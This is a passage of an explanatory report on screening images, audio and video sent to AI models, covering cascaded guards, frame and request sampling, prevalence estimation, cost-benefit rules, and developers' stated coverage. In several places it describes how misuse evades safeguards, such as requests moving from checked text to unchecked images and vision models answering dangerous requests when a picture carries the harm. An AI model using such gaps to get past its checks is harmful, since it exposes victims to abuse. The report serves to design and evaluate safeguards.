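| Second stage on everything | 100% | 20.0 | 540 | 360 | 90% |

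Adding the small image guard raises the cost by a fifth and catches 14 times as many harmful images. Escalating every image to the second stage nearly doubles the original cost, but it catches as many harmful images as running the second stage on every request, at about a fifth of the cost. It costs less because only one request in ten has an image. If every request had one, escalating them all would cost slightly more than using no cascade.

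A company can also write an escalation rule for something the first stage is known to miss. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a child-safety filter whose first stage examines an image in 11.7 ms but doesn't read text. The filter escalates images that look unsafe or ambiguous and any image in which it detects text, so a harmless-looking picture with a threatening message still reaches the second stage, which can read it. Similarly, if the first stage reads only transcripts, a simple sound detector could escalate recordings with screams or gunshots.

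## Sampling: checking some frames, some requests or some users

Sampling checks only some inputs, whereas a cascade runs at least a cheap check on all of them. In the earlier example, checking a random 5% of 10 million photographs a day would cost $185, compared with $554 for the cascade. But the sample would on average miss at least 95% of the harmful photographs, while the cascade could catch most of them.

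A company can sample within an upload, for example by checking some frames of a video, or across its traffic, by checking some requests or users. It can also combine sampling with a cascade. SafeLens, for instance, checks every video but not every frame.

### Frames, seconds and pages

Suppose a guard checks one frame every Δ seconds, starting at a random moment, and a harmful event lasts d seconds. If the event is shorter than the gap between checked frames, it fills a share d/Δ of that gap, so:

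probability that a checked frame shows the event = d / Δ (at most 1)

| Length of the event | One frame every 0.5 s | One frame every 1 s | One frame every 10 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 s | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 s | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 5 s | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The guard also has to recognise the harm. At one frame a second, a guard with 60% recall would catch a 0.2-second event only 12% of the time.

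Many guards limit the number of frames they take from each video, which weakens the check as videos get longer. Nahin and colleagues gave SafeLens between 2 and 20 frames per video, and at most one per second. In a ten-minute video, 20 evenly spaced frames are 30 seconds apart, so a three-second event has a 10% chance of appearing in one of them.

Such limits are meant to reduce cost. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports that InternVL2, an open model that accepts images and video, uses 256 tokens per frame. At that rate and Llama Guard 4's price, checking all 1,800 frames of a one-minute video would cost about 8 cents, and checking 60 of them about 0.3 cents.

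Chen and colleagues argue that evenly spaced frames can miss critical moments, while checking every frame repeats a lot of work. Their guard first uses a small network to divide the video into events, then checks one frame from each. This works if the harm stays visible throughout the event. Because the small network has to process the whole video first, the method is closer to a cascade than to random sampling.

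Sampling a recording may capture only part of a sentence. If a guard checks a five-second clip from every 30 seconds of audio, a two-second threat has a 10% chance of falling entirely inside a clip and a 13% chance of falling only partly inside one. In the daily-cost example, this sampling would lower the cost for one-minute recordings from $4,536 to $1,656, but the guard would miss most short threats.

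For documents, the chance of checking a harmful page depends on how many pages are harmful. A guard that checks three random pages of a 20-page scan has a 15% chance of checking a harmful one if only one page is harmful, 60% if five are and 99% if 15 are. Page sampling can therefore detect a manual that is harmful throughout, but it will usually miss one harmful page in a long report.

In all these cases, the company should choose what to check at random, because people can learn to avoid a predictable pattern.

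### Harm that no single frame shows

Checking every frame prevents the guard from missing a brief event, but a guard that judges each frame separately can still miss harm that depends on the order of events. For example, a video might show someone dropping a tablet into a glass and then handing the glass to another person. Each frame could look harmless, although the sequence suggests a poisoning.

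*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often a frame-by-frame filter misses harm that emerges over time in AI-generated video. The study took 123 requests from two categories of a publicly available safety benchmark that are meant to produce this kind of harm. A video generator turned the requests into 97-frame clips, each clip lasting about four seconds. An image checker examined eight evenly spaced frames from each clip and blocked the clip if any of them looked unsafe. Another model judged the same eight frames together, in order.

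The image checker passed 107 clips that the other model judged harmful. When the researchers ran the checker on all 97 frames of each clip, it found an unsafe frame in 35 of these clips. Checking 12 times as many frames therefore caught only about a third of the missed clips.

The researchers recruited 110 participants to find out whether people would also consider the clips harmful. The study used 61 clips that the eight-frame check had passed and 64 harmless ones for comparison. Each participant viewed the material in only one of five forms.

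| What participants viewed | Missed clips that they would block | Harmless clips that they would block |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video in the right order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight frames in the right order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Video played backwards | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Participants would have blocked most of the clips when they watched them as ordinary videos, but few when the frames were out of order. For the clips in which all 97 frames had passed the checker, participants flagged 5.4% of single frames, compared with 4.6% for harmless clips, a difference small enough to be chance. A better image checker would therefore find little in these clips if it still judged one frame at a time.

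The result for eight frames is more encouraging because it suggests that a guard could find much of this harm without processing more frames, as long as it considers them together and in order. The researchers built a simple detector that does this. It distinguished the missed clips from shuffled versions of the same clips with an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing. Participants' ratings reached 0.84. The detector is only a proof of concept, because the researchers didn't measure how often it would block harmless videos.

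The study has several limits. It tested what a model produces, not what users upload, and it used a filter that the researchers assembled from open-source parts instead of a live service. They chose the filter's threshold using only 30 harmless clips, too few to set it precisely. The model that judged harm also made mistakes, although when it judged videos in the right order to be harmful, participants agreed 87% of the time. All the requests came from categories in which harm unfolds over time, so the study doesn't show how common such harm is in ordinary video.

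An upload filter that scores each frame separately and acts on the highest score gives the same result whatever order the frames are in, and changing the threshold doesn't fix this.

### Stopping a video as it plays

A company can check sampled frames to stop a harmful video before it ends. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, using a generator that shows each part of a video as soon as it is ready. Each video had 81 frames and lasted about five seconds. They counted the harmful frames a viewer would see before the filter stopped the video.

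| Check | Average harmful frames shown per unsafe request |
|---|---:|
| None | 46.25 |
| Image checker, one frame a second | 14.20 |
| Image checker, 16 frames a second | 9.36 |
| Video model, a few parts chosen at random | 37.20 |
| Video model, a few parts chosen by a small guard | 2.35 |
| Video model, every part | 0.91 |

Checking one frame a second prevented about 69% of the exposure. Checking every frame, at 16 frames a second, prevented only another 10%. The video model did much better because it examined the frames in each part of the video together. It was also faster, taking 1.85 seconds of processing per video, compared with 4.55 for the image checker at 16 frames a second.

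Random sampling did badly with the video model because the budget allowed it to check fewer than half of the videos. At its lowest rate, the image checker examined a similar number of frames but spread them across every video. Harm in these videos usually continued once it started, so checking a few well-spaced frames was enough to stop many of the videos.

The small guard checks the generator's internal activations for every part of the video and sends suspicious parts to the video model, which makes the method a cascade. With almost the same budget, the cascade left 2.35 harmful frames and random sampling left 37.20, which shows the value of briefly checking every part.

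The video model also helped produce the labels used to score the filters, which could have favoured it. But when people labelled 70 of the videos instead, checking every part with the video model still did best, the cascade was a close second, and random sampling did much worse. Like the September study, this one tested generated video, so its figures may not apply to users' uploads.

### Checking a share of requests

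A company can also leave whole requests unchecked. Suppose it checks a random share s of requests, and a user sends n harmful ones. Each harmful request goes unchecked with probability 1 − s, so all of them go unchecked with probability (1 − s)^n. Therefore:

probability of checking at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^n

| Share of requests checked | User sends 1 harmful request | User sends 10 | User sends 50 |
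|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

If the guard recognises every harmful request it checks, sampling 5% of requests catches 92% of users who send 50 harmful requests but only 5% of those who send one. If the guard has a recall of 60%, meaning it recognises 60% of the harmful requests it checks, the company catches 3% of harmful requests instead of 5%, and 78% of the users who send 50.

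With 5% sampling, the first harmful request that the company checks is, on average, the user's 20th, and catching the user then doesn't undo the answers to the earlier ones. The formula also assumes that the company can tell that the requests come from the same person.

Sampling therefore suits harm that people repeat and that does limited damage each time. If someone uploads hundreds of scanned identity cards to have them altered, the company can close the account after checking a few. Sampling is a poor choice when a single answer can do serious damage, such as by working out a stranger's home address from a photograph. It is also a poor choice for detecting requests for help with weapons, because missing one user could be catastrophic, even though Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that such help would take dozens of queries.

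False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose a harmless user sends 1,000 requests, the company checks 50, and the guard has a false-positive rate of 1%. If the guard's errors are independent, the user has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. The company could wait for two flags before acting against an account. With 5% sampling and a perfect guard, it would then catch 72% of users who send 50 harmful requests, compared with 92% if it acted on the first flag.

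#### Requests, conversations or users

A company can check 5% of requests, or it can choose 5% of users and check everything they send. Sampling users catches only 5% of the harmful ones, however many requests they make, but it lets the guard connect a photograph in one message with a question in the next. If the company instead samples messages independently at 5%, it checks both messages in only one of every 400 such pairs.

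Sampling whole conversations is a useful compromise. It gives the guard the necessary context, and a user who starts many harmful conversations is still likely to have at least one of them sampled.

### Putting more checks where harm is likely

A company can catch more harmful requests with the same number of checks by focusing on new accounts and accounts a guard has flagged before. In an invented example, a company can check 50,000 of a million requests, and a risk-weighted plan uses 40,000 of those checks on the riskier accounts.

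| | New or previously flagged accounts | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All requests | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests checked, 5% of all traffic | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmful requests checked, risk-weighted plan | 240 | 4 | 244 |

The risk-weighted plan checks almost five times as many harmful requests, but it checks only about 1% of those from other accounts, so someone with a long, clean record is much less likely to be caught. New users also face eight times as many checks as before, and so more false alarms. If the company stopped checking established accounts entirely, it would have no way to notice when they started sending harmful requests.

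Anthropic relaxes some checks for organisations it trusts. According to Anthropic, users who need its models for sensitive scientific work can apply for exemptions from some of its real-time blocking. Before granting one, the company reviews their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the blocking back on if it suspects misuse.

### Checking stored traffic

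Sampling works well with offline monitoring, because a company can run a slow guard on stored inputs when hardware is idle. For example, it could run the ten-second reasoning guard from Na's comparison on a random 1% of 10 million daily photographs. That would take about 281 hours on one graphics processor, or one day on 12.

Checking requests after they have been answered is a bigger problem when users repeat harmful requests quickly. Suppose the company checks 5% of requests every night. A user who sends one harmful request a day will get about 20 answers before the company finds one, almost the same as if it checked 5% of requests immediately. A user who sends 50 in an hour will get all 50 answers before the nightly check runs.

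The company can still close the account or improve its real-time filters afterwards. When Anthropic discovers a method that gets past its real-time classifiers, it can often adjust them within one to ten days. It also planned to run its offline monitors on the accounts of people it pays to attack its safeguards. Since Anthropic knows what these people are trying to do, it can directly test whether the monitors would notice a real attacker.

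Offline monitoring also depends on what a company keeps. Anthropic says its monitoring is subject to limits on data retention and privacy. A company that deletes uploaded images as soon as the model has answered can't check them later, and one that keeps only the text of each conversation can check only the text.

### Measuring how common a harm is

The one-frame-a-second checker described above samples to stop harm. A company can also sample to estimate prevalence, the share of its traffic that is harmful. A small random sample can be enough for this, even though it leaves almost all harmful inputs unchecked.

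Pinterest, an image-sharing site, takes such samples every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts violating its rules. Pinterest uses an AI model that accepts text and images to label the sampled posts, and people check some of the labels. The company uses the labels only for measurement, not to act against posts or users.

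Violations are rare, so Pinterest makes popular posts and posts with high risk scores more likely to enter the sample. For the three policies that the researchers report, adding the risk scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. A simple count would therefore exaggerate prevalence, so Pinterest gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be chosen.

The same correction works in the risk-weighted example above. The company checked 40% of requests from risky accounts and found 240 harmful ones, which implies 600 in that group. It checked about 1.1% of the other requests and found about 4 harmful ones, which implies roughly 400. The estimated total is 1,000, which is correct. The correction works only if the company records each request's chance of being checked and gives every request some chance.

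For a simple random sample and a rare harm, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(prevalence / sample size)

If 0.1% of photographs are harmful, a sample of 50,000 gives a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. The margin is almost the same whether the company receives 10 million photographs or a billion. At the price in the earlier example, checking the sample would cost about $18.

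#### Errors in the labels

A larger sample can't correct a guard that often mislabels harmless images. If r is the guard's recall and f is its false-positive rate, then:

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

The hypothetical guard described at the start flagged 555 of 10,000 photographs, although only 100 were harmful. Someone who treated every flag as correct would estimate prevalence at 5.55% instead of 1%. Dobi and colleagues point out that even a false-positive rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the estimate when the true prevalence is 0.1%.

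If the company knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

For the invented guard, this is (5.55% − 5%) / (60% − 5%), or 1%. But a small error in f, the false-positive rate, can change the result a lot. If the company assumes f is 5% when it is really 4.5%, it will estimate prevalence at 0.1% instead of 1%. For rare harms, it should therefore use the most accurate guard it can afford, or have people review the flagged images.

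YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules by sampling views and sending the videos to human reviewers, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Google hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method, and Barnett (2021) called it "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*.

#### Users or messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI did not explain how it selected the conversations behind these estimates. It warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such low figures.

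The measured rate also depends on whether you count users or messages. If a million users each send 20 messages a week, and 1,500 of them each send one harmful image, 0.15% of users have sent harmful content but only 0.0075% of messages contain it. The lower figure might make image screening seem unnecessary, even though both figures are based on the same 1,500 people. OpenAI doesn't estimate rates for images or voice separately, so we can't tell from its figures whether the problem is more or less common there than in text.

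## The argument for screening only text, premise by premise

Cascades and sampling make it cheaper to check images and recordings, but a company may still argue that it doesn't need to check them at all. The strongest version of this argument accepts that images can be harmful. Its claim is that a text check and the company's other safeguards leave too little harm to justify a second set of checks. It has five premises:

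1. Most harmful requests reveal themselves in their wording.
2. An attached image or recording rarely decides whether a request is harmful.
3. The host model's safety training and the checks on its answers catch most of what remains.
4. Guards for images and audio raise too many false alarms to be worth running on the rest.
5. The money would prevent more harm if the company spent it on something else.

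If 95% of harmful requests can be caught from their wording and the other safeguards stop 90% of the rest, only five in every 1,000 harmful requests get through. An image guard with 60% recall would stop three of those five. These percentages are invented, and the argument depends on how close they are to the real ones.

### Harm that shows in the wording

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, found that text-only requests drew harmful answers slightly more often overall than requests that combined text with an image. They had expected images to make attacks more effective. They had 26 experienced testers write 363 harmful requests with text and an image, plus a text-only equivalent of each, and sent all 726 to four models from 2024. Seventeen people then rated the answers for harm without knowing which kind of request had led to them. One model, Alibaba's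 Qwen VL Plus, gave harmful answers more often when the request included an image.

This is good evidence for the first premise, but the test's design favours text screening. In 211 of the 363 combined requests, the words were harmful and the image was harmless, so the harm was in the part a text guard checks. Only 63 paired a harmful image with harmless words. Because every request had a text equivalent, the test also tended to leave out harm that words alone can't reproduce.

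Reports of child sexual abuse material suggest the opposite. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a US organisation that collects such reports from companies and the public. In 2025 it received more than 182,000 reports about people possessing, generating or trying to generate abuse material with AI, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 145,000 of these, about four in five, concerned people who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file without a text prompt, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. About 30,000 more concerned people who uploaded a file and also typed a prompt.

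These counts don't show what share of all misuse is visible in text. Companies can find known abuse images by comparing hashes, but that doesn't work for text, so the reports probably over-represent files. Some reports may also omit a prompt that the user typed. But if NCMEC's description is accurate, a text guard would have had no text to check in most of these cases.

Even when there is a prompt, it can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them in detail. Many people ask for descriptions of harmless pictures, so the wording is weak evidence of abuse. OpenAI detects these uploads with hashes and an image classifier.

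The first premise is therefore more plausible for some harms than for others. Users usually have to ask for instructions for a fraud, but they may only have to upload an illegal photograph to have it altered.

### Why text checks do well in tests

Zhang and colleagues, whose probes add less than a millisecond to a request, also tested whether a check needs the picture. They paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request. A probe given a plain gray image instead of the photograph reached an AUROC of 0.9645, meaning it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 96% of the time. A probe given the real photograph did slightly worse, at 0.939. The result didn't depend on obvious danger words, since a probe without the photograph still reached 0.976 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard-related terms.

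The test's design guaranteed that the photographs couldn't help, so this result supports screening only text less strongly than it seems to. Each photograph appeared once with a harmful request and once with a harmless one, so only the wording could separate the two. MSSBench has the opposite design and gives the opposite result. Its photographs each keep the same label whatever the user asks, and the Qwen probe that reached 0.899 on new photographs used only the image. By the same reasoning, a company could conclude from MSSBench that it should screen only images.

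Zhang and colleagues use food to explain what both kinds of test leave out:

| Request | Photograph of fresh food | Photograph of spoiled food |
|---|---|---|
| Describe this dish | Harmless | Harmless |
| How do I prepare and serve this dish? | Harmless | Harmful |

They built 600 groups of four on this pattern, combining a safe and a hazardous scene with a request for a description and a request for help with an action. A check succeeds if it scores the harmful combination highest of the four. A text-only check can't succeed more than half the time, because the two serving requests use the same words and so get the same score. An image-only check has the same limit, because the two requests about spoiled food share the same picture. A probe that used both the picture and the words succeeded in 95.8% of groups with Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% with the smaller SmolVLM2.

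AUROC would have hidden most of this failure. Suppose a text check scores every serving request above every request for a description. The harmful case then scores higher than two of the three harmless ones and ties with the third. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.833. Despite this fairly high score, a product that relied on the check would have to block either everyone who asks how to serve a dish or no one.

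Older tests made the job even easier for text checks. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined four collections of image-and-text pairs and found that the words usually repeated what the picture showed, such as a question about an online gambling site next to a picture of gambling. In each collection, an AI judge, Llama Guard 3 Vision, rated fewer than 1% of the pairs as harmful only because of the image. A text guard that ignored the pictures would therefore miss almost no additional harmful pairs on these tests. The true share may be higher, because the same judge missed almost all the harmful images in one of Na's tests.

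Some newer tests have similar problems. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) ran 14 open models on six sets of safety questions about images. On one set, HoliSafe, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.914 using only the text of the request. On MSSBench's chat questions, the text could not separate safe cases from unsafe ones, because each safe scene shared its request with an unsafe scene. But the unsafe photographs tended to be larger, so a rule based only on image size labelled 82.3% of cases correctly, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models in the comparison.

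None of this shows how often the picture determines whether a request is harmful in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built their groups so that it always would. Other researchers have found more ways this can happen. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) covers sets of images that are harmless individually but imply something harmful together, without any text. *COMIC* (2026) describes how a harmless-looking picture can become harmful when the user asks for a particular operation, such as translating or summarising some of the writing in it. The cloned voices and screams in AudioGuard's benchmark are comparable cases in audio.

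The second premise is therefore a claim about a company's own traffic. The company can test it by having reviewers label a sample of requests twice, first without the attachment and then with it. The attachment is decisive for the share of harmful requests that reviewers recognise only the second time.

A company that finds many such cases may not need a large model to catch them. Zhang and colleagues encoded the picture and the request separately and trained a probe on both sets of activations, and the probe still succeeded in 93.0% of groups with Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe in effect adds a danger score for the scene to a danger score for the request. A company can't add these scores if its image check and text check each return only "safe" or "unsafe".

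### What the host model and the answer check catch

The third premise relies on safeguards failing independently. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests with images reach a host model that refuses 80% of them, leaving 200 harmful answers. If a text guard catches 80% of those answers, 40 get through. In practice, safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. If the host model answers because it didn't recognise the danger in the picture, its answer probably won't mention the danger, and the text guard lacks the same information. If the guard catches only 30% of the 200 harmful answers, 140 get through.

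In the food example, the instructions for serving a dish read the same whether the food is fresh or spoiled, so the text contains nothing for a guard to flag. The guard is more likely to catch the problem if the answer mentions it.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested image editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba with whatever training and filters the companies had built in. They combined 660 images, half of them unsafe, with nine editing instructions. The table gives the results for the Google and OpenAI editors, both from 2025.

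| Share of requests refused | Google's editor | OpenAI's editor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful instruction, any image | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harmless instruction, ordinary photograph | 3.6% | 0.7% |

When the instruction was harmful, the image made almost no difference. Google's editor allowed 13.1% of these requests with safe images and 12.7% with unsafe ones. Both editors' responses depended much more on the instruction than on the image.

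Some of the edits they allowed may have been reasonable. Brightening a violent photograph doesn't necessarily create new harm, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right response is debatable. Sexual content was an exception to the pattern. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's editor allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in that category but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed 65.9% of edits to safe images and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones. The researchers suggest that classifiers for nudity are more mature. If so, better image checks are possible for at least some other harms too.

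Training can also carry over poorly from text to images. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, studied LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that refused a dangerous instruction in words but answered when a picture supplied the dangerous part. They found that the model gave too little weight to that part of the picture, and that adding a short written description of the image made safe and unsafe requests easier to tell apart. Similarly, *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that training image-generating models on text to refuse a topic did not make them less able to draw it.

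Newer host models recognise more. In the comparison by Barrios and Barrios, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labelled 82.5% of unsafe scenes and 94.3% of safe ones. But a model that can label a danger when asked may still fail to mention it in an ordinary answer. In one case, a photographer standing on a railway track asks for camera settings to capture moving trains. Two small open models rated this scene as riskier than a view from above a rail yard. When asked the photographer's question without any safety instruction, both explained shutter speeds but did not mention the track.

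The third premise is therefore more convincing for a company with a strong host model than for one with a small, cheap model. Published recall also overstates an image guard's value, because it includes obvious cases that the host model would have refused anyway. The company needs to know the guard's recall on the harmful inputs that its other safeguards miss, which is likely to be lower.

### When a check pays for itself

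Whether a guard is worth its false alarms depends on how much harm it prevents. For one input, let q be the probability that it is harmful and gets past the other safeguards, r the guard's recall on such inputs, and H the harm in dollars if one gets through. Checking the input prevents q × r × H dollars of harm on average.

The check costs c in computing. It also blocks a harmless input with probability f, at a cost of B each time. Almost all inputs are harmless, so the average cost of wrong blocks is very close to f × B. The check is worth running when:

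q × r × H > c + f × B

Dividing both sides by q × r gives the smallest harm that justifies the check:

H > (c + f × B) / (q × r)

Suppose one photograph in a million is harmful and gets past the other safeguards, and the guard catches 60% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless photographs. At the prices used earlier, adding a photograph to a text check costs about $0.0003. Set B at 10 cents per wrong flag, with 5 cents for staff time, as in the earlier appeals example, and 5 cents for the user's annoyance. Wrong flags then add about $0.0001 per photograph, which brings the total to $0.0004. Screening is worth this cost only if H exceeds $0.0004 / 0.0000006, or about $670.

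At the same rates, a company that checks 10 million photographs in a day spends $3,000 on computing and loses $1,000 to wrong blocks. Ten of the photographs are harmful and the guard stops six, at a cost of about $670 for each one stopped.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold rises to about $2,170. Wrong blocks then make up about three-quarters of the cost, so the company would gain more from a guard that raises fewer false alarms than from a cheaper one. A cheaper guard would help most at the lower rate, where computing makes up three-quarters of the cost. Computing and wrong blocks cost the same at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

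Longer inputs raise the threshold because they take more computing. If a guard were equally accurate on every modality and had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold would be about $740 for a minute of audio and $4,900 for a minute of video.

#### Why almost every flag is wrong

Out of a million photographs, the guard in the first example flags 0.6 harmful ones on average and 1,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,670 is correct. The next table repeats the calculation for more common harms, leaving out harmful photographs that another safeguard would have stopped.

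| Harmful photographs that other safeguards miss | Correct flags, f = 0.1% | Smallest harm worth screening for | Correct flags, f = 1% | Smallest harm worth screening for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06% | $670 | 0.006% | $2,170 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | $67 | 0.06% | $217 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.7% | $6.70 | 0.6% | $22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37.5% | $0.67 | 5.7% | $2.17 |

Image guards have much higher precision in published tests than they would where harmful images are rare, because the tests contain far more of them. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports that a Google image guard had a precision of 80% to 96% on an internal test, depending on the type of harm. If only one image in a million were harmful, nearly all the images the same guard flagged would be harmless.

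At 10 cents each, 1,670 wrong flags cost only $167, though supporters of the fourth premise can fairly say that no team of reviewers wants to look at that many flags to find one real case. Wrong flags become a serious objection when the company responds to them harshly. If each flag closed a paying customer's account at a cost of $100, H would have to exceed about $167,000. A company with an imprecise guard can avoid this by declining only the flagged request, or by sending the image to a second check before acting against the user.

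The false-positive rate also has to be realistic. Google's image editor refused 3.6% of harmless requests about ordinary photographs (see the earlier table). At that rate, H would have to be about $6,500. Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on the guard and on the type of content, since it can be true for insults but not for abuse images.

### Who bears the harm

The rule's result depends on whose losses H includes. Suppose each harmful photograph that gets through does $50,000 of damage to someone in it, but costs the company only $500 in complaints and lost business. The guard would stop six a day, saving the company $3,000, but would cost $4,000 a day to run. If H includes only the company's losses, the company decides not to run it. The people in the photographs then suffer $300,000 of damage a day, which the guard would have prevented for $4,000.

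The people harmed when screening misses something are often not customers. NCMEC counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Customers can complain or switch to a competitor if a holiday photograph is wrongly blocked, but a child in an altered photograph may not know which product the offender used. A company that looks only at its own accounts will therefore give wrong blocks too much weight compared with missed harm.

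When a harm is hard to price, a company can still use the rule in reverse. If it rejects a check with the figures in the first example, it is treating the prevention of one case as worth less than $670. Its managers may find it easier to judge whether they would defend that decision than to choose a value for H.

### How common is harm when nobody looks?

The hardest number to find is q, because a company that doesn't check images has little way of knowing how many are harmful. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC show how much a count can change:

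| Period | Reports from OpenAI to NCMEC |
|---|---:|
| January to June 2024 | 947 |
| January to June 2025 | 75,027 |
| January to June 2026 | 126,597 |

The first figure comes from a WIRED article, *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the latest from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about fourfold over roughly the same time. OpenAI attributed part of the increase to more capacity to review content and to new products that accept image uploads. Some of the rise may reflect more abuse per user, but an estimate of q based on the 2024 count could have been far too low.

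Reporting rules have a similar effect. NCMEC received 323% more reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 than in 2024, after a US law began requiring companies to report it. NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic picture of the problem.

A rough calculation suggests that one in a million is a reasonable starting point for the rate of a single severe harm. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, or about 450 billion in six months at that rate. OpenAI reported 74,559 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, about one for every six million messages. If 5% of messages included an image and all the reported content was uploaded, the rate would be about one in 300,000 images.

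That estimate could be too high, because OpenAI also reports text requests and can count the same image more than once. It could also be too low, because the count covers only child abuse and endangerment, and only the cases OpenAI found. The q in the rule is the share that gets past the existing safeguards, and we can't measure that directly from a count of detected cases.

A small sample won't settle the question either. If a company examines n random photographs and finds no harmful ones, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3 / n. If reviewers who never make a mistake find no harmful images among 50,000, the true rate could still be 60 in a million, and the smallest harm worth screening for would be $11 instead of $670. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would have to examine about three million photographs and find no harmful ones.

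### Misuse moves to the unchecked input

The value of q also depends on what a company decides to check. Suppose a text guard blocks 900 harmful requests a day, and the people behind 270 of them try again with an image. If the company doesn't check images, its text guard stops only 630 of the requests and leaves the other 270 to the host model.

Suppose the company's other safeguards stop none of those 270. If the company receives 10 million photographs a day and ten were already harmful, 280 are now harmful. That raises q from one in a million to 28 in a million and lowers the smallest harm worth screening for from $670 to about $24. A company that measured q before improving its text guard would therefore underestimate the value of an image guard afterwards.

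The 270 is a guess, and it matters a great deal. People who ask for something harmful on impulse may give up after one refusal, but determined people will try other ways to get it. OpenAI has seen people it banned for illegal activity open new accounts. It also describes abuse that goes beyond typed requests, including uploads of illegal images as part of a fictional story. It doesn't say how many of these people had tried text first.

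Displacement also weakens the first premise over time. If most harmful requests can be recognized from their text today, that may be partly because senders haven't yet had a reason to use anything else. Displacement affects image guards too, since some people would switch to audio or video. But if switching takes effort and some of them give up, an image guard is still worth more than the first calculation suggests.

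### Better uses for the money

A check can pass the break-even rule and still be a poor use of money if the same money would stop more harmful requests elsewhere. Suppose the company could spend the same $4,000 a day on a better text guard that stops 20 more harmful requests a day. Each would cost $200 to stop, compared with $670 for the image guard, so the company should improve its text guard first.

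The next improvement to the text guard will probably achieve less. If spending another $4,000 a day stops only four more requests a day, each one stopped costs $1,000, and the image guard becomes the better purchase. The fifth premise is therefore less likely to be true the better a company's text screening already is.

The comparison also has to account for the severity of the harms, not just their number. If preventing one altered photograph of a child is worth $10,000 and preventing one insult is worth $10, the image guard prevents $60,000 of harm by stopping six photographs, while the text guard prevents $200 by stopping twenty insults.

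The fifth premise also justifies skipping the image check only if the company spends the savings on other safeguards. A company that saves $4,000 a day by leaving images unchecked and spends none of it on those safeguards can't rely on this premise.

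## How AI developers and safety frameworks justify their coverage

AI developers rarely publish the figures needed to apply the break-even rule. Anthropic explains in its May 2025 safeguards report that nobody can yet put a well-founded number on the risk of AI helping someone build a weapon. Developers therefore defend their coverage by pointing to the likeliest routes to a disaster, their remaining safeguards, tools they already run, or laws and official guidance. Arguments that justify coverage of text don't always apply to images and audio.

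### Blocking the likeliest routes to a disaster

Anthropic wrote the safeguards report to show that Claude Opus 4 met the company's own policy. The policy called for measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic took this to mean it had to identify the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help someone build such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in them.

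Anthropic considered two stricter readings, one requiring it to guard every path, however unlikely, and the other requiring it to stop the identified threats every time. It rejected both because it thought they would take too many resources for what they achieved and could draw effort away from other work on reducing risk. At launch, its classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to its companion report on Claude Opus 4.

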